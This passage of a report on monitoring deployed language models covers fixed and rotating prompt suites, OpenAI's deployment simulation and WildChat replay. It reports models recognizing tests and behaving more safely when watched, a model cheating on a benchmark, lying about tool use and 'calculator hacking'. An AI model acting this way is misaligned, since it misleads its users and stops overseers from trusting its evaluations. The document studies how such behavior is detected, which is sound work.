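Learning can make an unchanged model look better, or it can cancel out a real decline. Suppose an update teaches a model to give safe responses to half the suite's prompts, either because it has memorized them or because it recognizes them as tests. The measured unsafe rate is then half the real one:

| Real unsafe rate before and after the update | Measured unsafe rate before and after | What the operator sees |
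|---|---|---|
| 2% and 2% | 2% and 1% | An improvement that didn't happen |
| 2% and 3% | 2% and 1.5% | An improvement, although the model is less safe |
| 2% and 4% | 2% and 2% | No change, although the model is half as safe |

A second CUSUM, tuned to a fall in the unsafe rate, would raise an alarm in the first two cases. The operator could then investigate before treating the fall as an improvement. In the third case, no chart of the overall rate would raise an alarm.

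Results for individual prompts might still reveal the third case. If all 200 prompts start with a 2% unsafe rate and each gets five responses a day, each has about three unsafe responses in the 30 days before the update. In the 30 days after it, half the prompts have none and the others have about six. By chance, only about 10 of the 200 prompts would have none, so 100 would stand out. This check works for memorized prompts, but not if the model recognizes a random half of the responses as tests, because the rate on every prompt then stays at 2%.

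Tests of ability have the same weakness. Suppose a model passes 60% of a coding suite, and an update makes it memorize a tenth of the tasks. If it now passes all of those but its pass rate on the rest falls to 55.6%, its overall score is still 60%.

The results for Claude Fable show how large a false improvement might be. On a suite whose prompts included the line about a benchmark, replacing Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 would cut the cheating rate by 46 points, from 53% to 7%. Without the line, the rate would fall by 23 points, from 57% to 34%. On this one task, half of the measured improvement would come from the model's response to that line.

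### Why keep a suite fixed anyway

These problems matter less for daily monitoring than for ranking new models with a fixed test. Answering a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so if a provider keeps the same weights behind an endpoint, the model can't learn the prompts, even if it receives the same 200 every day for a year. Anything it memorized before monitoring began is already in the baseline.

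On such an endpoint, customers most need to catch faults such as routing errors, faulty serving software and undisclosed quantization. These faults don't involve new training, so learning can't disguise them, though a saturated or partly memorized suite detects them more slowly.

There are two exceptions. Some services store information from earlier conversations, so the operator should run the suite with memory turned off. A provider could also recognize the repeated prompts and send them to a better model than other customers get. A regulator checking whether a company still serves a certified model has to consider this, but a business checking for accidental faults can usually ignore it.

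Fixed prompts also make runs easier to compare. In the earlier example, where 10 of 200 prompts caused all the unsafe responses, an operator who drew new prompts every day would need more than twice as many responses for the same precision. New prompts may also differ in difficulty. If an operator replaced a fifth of a suite with prompts that cause unsafe responses 5% of the time instead of 1%, the overall rate would rise from 1% to 1.8% even if the model hadn't changed.

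A bad result is worth investigating even after a model has learned a suite. If the model suddenly fails items it had memorized, something has probably gone wrong in the model, the serving software or the grader. A steady or improved score is much weaker evidence, because learning could have produced it.

The operator can therefore compare runs directly while the weights stay the same, but the first run after an update calls for more caution. If a provider doesn't announce its updates, a sensitive change test can show when the model has probably changed. Border inputs suit this test because they have no correct answer for a model to learn.

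## Replaying recent conversations and renewing a suite

A developer can keep its tests close to current use by replaying real conversations on a new model before release. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and published its results in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent, de-identified conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
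2. Have the candidate model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading rule for each kind of misbehavior and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same rules to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results.

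### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers fixed their main forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before they looked at the outcomes. The table shows some of the best and worst, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Category | Actual rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
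| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

(In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking.

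The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's traditional test, which uses conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the real rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes and the traditional test predicted 7. Three of the traditional test's six misses were in extremism, where none of the models had given an unsafe response on it, so it could not predict a change. In the 10 cases outside extremism, the simulation's advantage was much smaller, with 9 correct predictions to the traditional test's 7.

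A simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in those categories, and nobody knows before a release which ones they will be. The simulation is therefore more useful for warning of large changes than for predicting exact rates.

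Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service. To show this, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations on GPT-5.4. This replay should have reproduced the real rates but often did not. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

OpenAI has since begun comparing one simulation with another, so that constant errors in the method cancel out. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations on both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% and that harmful mental health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The test used a 10% significance level with no correction for the number of categories, so about one in ten categories would look significant by chance.

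### The rarest behaviors it can find

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of misbehavior takes more data than counting a known one, because a single odd response is easy to overlook. The researchers assumed that their automatic search would detect any new behavior that appeared at least ten times. To have a 99.5% chance of appearing ten times, a behavior must appear 20 times on average. That is a rate of about 1 in 35,000 for the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, and it would be 1 in 10,000 for 200,000 conversations.

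The search found no new misbehavior in GPT-5.4. It would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before that model's release. But calculator hacking was the only new misalignment OpenAI knew of in the period, and it was fairly common, so we can't infer much from it about how often the search would miss rarer misbehavior.

Comparing two models also takes many responses. If a behavior doubles from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000, replaying 200,000 conversations on each model gives about a 73% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level.

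### Whether models recognize the replay as a test

Replayed conversations contain few of the clues that give tests away. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or a test, and separately measured how often its written reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment or considered how someone might grade or monitor it:

| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
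|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 27% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

Some of the traditional tests were easy to recognize because they consisted of exam questions or required a file called "solution.py". GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations, whereas a new model has to continue another model's, which might make it more likely to detect that it is being tested.

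Later results for coding work are somewhat concerning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed written signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases in the simulated coding sessions described earlier, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so part of the difference may come from Astra itself.

### Simulating tools

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and the results depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' outputs.

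The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then had to tell the real continuation from a simulated one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

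This figure was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a newer judge. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its employees used the model. This comparison is better evidence than the judge's verdicts because it checks the forecast against what happened.

### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether they can use WildChat instead. This public dataset contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published.

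The main paper reports results for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, each of which rewrote the last response in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts from the WildChat conversations missed the real rates of misbehavior in ChatGPT by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

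Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that chance could explain.

WildChat is much less useful for agents. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agentic work than in the others. About two thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

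They also sent 10,000 of the prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the responses. For the 11 models that Anthropic's automated auditing tool Petri had also tested, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. This agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may largely measure common faults, such as hallucination and poor judgment about when to refuse. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models.

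A customer could therefore use WildChat to look for large differences between two versions of a chat model, but it is a poor choice for detecting small ones. Because it is public, newer models may also have trained on it.

### What replay leaves out

The older model shaped every conversation in the replay. Suppose it refused a dangerous request and the user gave up. A new model that agreed might have received ten more dangerous requests, but the replay contains only the first. In early experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But they caution that good results for similar GPT-5 models don't show that the method would work for a much more capable model.

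People also use a new model differently, for example because it has new tools, and the way they use a model changes even while the model stays the same. In the typical category, misbehavior rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. The researchers think that replaying only the most recent conversations might reduce the error.

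Privacy limits which conversations a developer can replay. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. If people prefer temporary chats for sensitive subjects, the forecasts may be least accurate for those subjects.

Even a large replay will probably miss the rarest failures. A replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million, so developers still need prompts designed to provoke such failures.

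### What new prompts cost

Replaying new conversations every day keeps a suite current but makes its results noisier. In the earlier example, where 10 of the 200 prompts cause all the unsafe responses, drawing new prompts every day raises the variance of the daily count from 8.0 to 17.5.

The increase occurs because the number of dangerous prompts now varies too. If 5% of the pool is dangerous, that number has a variance of 200 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5, and each dangerous prompt adds one unsafe response a day on average.

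In general, for K prompts with m responses each, redrawing the prompts adds

extra variance = K m² V

where V is the variance of the unsafe rate across prompts, here 0.0019. For a fixed total of 1,000 responses, K is 1,000/m, so the extra variance is proportional to m. The operator can therefore avoid most of the cost by sending 1,000 different prompts once each. The extra variance is then only 1.9, and the total is 9.9.

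The detection delay is roughly proportional to the variance. A CUSUM takes about 14 days to detect a rise from 1% to 1.3% when the variance is 9.9. It would take about 11 days with the fixed suite and about 25 with 200 new prompts a day.

Sending each new prompt once also covers more kinds of request. Over 30 days, the operator would test 30,000 prompts and have a 95% chance of including a trigger that appears in 1 of every 10,000 prompts. A fixed suite of 200 would have a 2% chance. But if the prompts come from real use, a change in what people ask can cause an alarm on the chart even if the model hasn't changed.

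Replacing the suite even once causes the same problem. One random set of 200 prompts might contain 10 dangerous ones and the next 13, which would look exactly like a rise from 1% to 1.3%. The difference between two such sets has a standard deviation of 4.4 unsafe responses a day, and that difference lasts as long as the operator keeps the new set.

### Replacing prompts without losing the history

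The operator can limit this effect by keeping a fixed core of prompts and replacing only the rest. Suppose 150 of the 200 prompts never change and the operator replaces the other 50 every three months. The replacements don't affect a chart of the core alone, but that chart uses a quarter fewer responses, so its delay grows from 11 days to about 15.

To keep using the full count, the operator needs to know how much the new prompts differ from the ones they replace. Running both sets for the same 30 days, on the same model, gives an estimate:

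adjusted count = new count − (average of new prompts − average of old prompts during the overlap)

Replacing 50 prompts without the overlap shifts the daily count by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of 2.2. The overlap reduces this uncertainty to about 0.4 but requires 7,500 extra responses. The remaining errors add up over repeated replacements, to about 0.7 after four and 1.5 after 16. The core shows whether a slow trend in the adjusted count is real.

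OpenAI's health tests show why an overlap is useful. OpenAI thinks its older test, HealthBench, is close to the point where noise hides further progress. It recommends HealthBench Professional but reports both. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the HealthBench score rose from 56.5 to 57.0 and the HealthBench Professional score rose from 51.8 to 60.5. If OpenAI had switched tests between the two models, readers could not have compared them on either test.

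An overlap on the old model is impossible if the provider has already replaced it. Educational testing has a method for a similar problem. Two groups of students take different versions of an exam that share some questions, called anchor items. Results on the anchor items show how much the groups differ in ability, and the rest of the difference in scores must come from the exams.

In a replay suite, the core prompts can be the anchor items and the old and new models the two groups. A simple version of the method, known as the Rasch model, gives each model a general tendency θ and each prompt a level of provocation b:

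log-odds of an unsafe response = θ + b

Suppose the unsafe rate on the core rises from 1% to 1.5% after an update. This is a rise of 0.41 in the log-odds. If the new model has an unsafe rate of 4% on a new set of prompts, subtracting 0.41 from its log-odds gives an estimate of 2.7% for the old model, which never saw those prompts. (For a whole set of prompts this is an approximation, because the formula applies to each prompt separately.)

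The estimate assumes that the update affected the core and the new prompts equally. It fails if the update changed the model's behavior on only one subject, or if the model has learned the core prompts. If the model has learned them, it looks safer on the core than it really is, and the new prompts wrongly appear unusually provocative. Exam boards face the same problem when anchor questions leak. An operator can look for core prompts whose results changed very differently from the rest and leave them out of the calculation.

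### Reserve prompts and new baselines

Private reserve prompts check for learning more directly. The operator writes them together with the core but doesn't send them to the provider until scores on the core improve suspiciously. If the model does much worse on the reserve than on the core, it has probably learned the core's prompts.

A randomly chosen reserve is a weak check, because the unsafe rates of two random sets of 200 prompts can easily differ by 0.4 percentage points. Matched pairs work better. The operator writes two similar versions of each prompt and randomly puts one in the core and the other in the reserve. If both versions are equally likely to elicit an unsafe response and learning has halved the core's unsafe rate from 1% to 0.5%, running both sets for four days would show a difference of nearly three standard deviations. Running the reserve sends its prompts to the provider,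 so the operator can then move them into the rotating part and write new ones.

OpenAI used a related check for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says that half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks came from an attacking model that had not produced any of Astra's training data.

Every change to the model, the prompts or the grader calls for a new baseline, and the operator should change only one of them at a time. If the provider updates the model during an overlap, the operator has to restart the comparison, so it makes sense to run a sensitive change test every day of the overlap. An operator who saves every response can apply a new grader to the old responses.

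Without such a link, OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts of GPT-5.5's behavior against the real rates, because it had changed its simulation too much since making them.

### Comparing the designs

The table uses the same example, with a 5% share of dangerous prompts. Delays are for a rise from 1% to 1.3%.

| Design | Responses | Delay | What it detects | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
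| 200 fixed prompts, five times each | 1,000 a day | 11 days | Changes on known prompts | Goes stale, and a new model may have learned it |
| 150 core and 50 rotating prompts, charting the core alone | 1,000 a day, plus 7,500 per replacement | 15 days | Changes on known prompts, plus failures on newer ones | Needs overlap periods |
| 200 new prompts a day, five times each | 1,000 a day | 25 days | Changes in the model or its use | Much noisier |
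| 1,000 new prompts a day, once each | 1,000 a day | 14 days | The same, and more rare triggers | Needs a steady supply of prompts |
| 1,000 new prompts a day, sent to the endpoint and a stored reference model | 2,000 a day | 23 days | Changes in the endpoint, with most effects of changing use removed | Needs a stable reference model |
| 100 fixed prompts five times each and 500 new ones once each | 1,000 a day | 13 days | Changes on known prompts and many rare triggers | Less precise for each part |
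| Deployment simulation | 200,000 or more per model | Before release | Large changes in behaviors as rare as 1 in 10,000 | Needs private conversations and the unreleased model |

For a business that can draw prompts from its own users' requests, the mix of fixed and new prompts looks like the best choice. It detects the rise only about two days later than the fixed suite and tests 15,000 new prompts a month.

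If the unsafe rate rises on the new prompts but not on the fixed ones, the operator can resend some of last month's new prompts. If the rate on those is higher than it was last month, the model has changed in a way the fixed prompts don't cover. If it is the same, people have probably started asking for different things.
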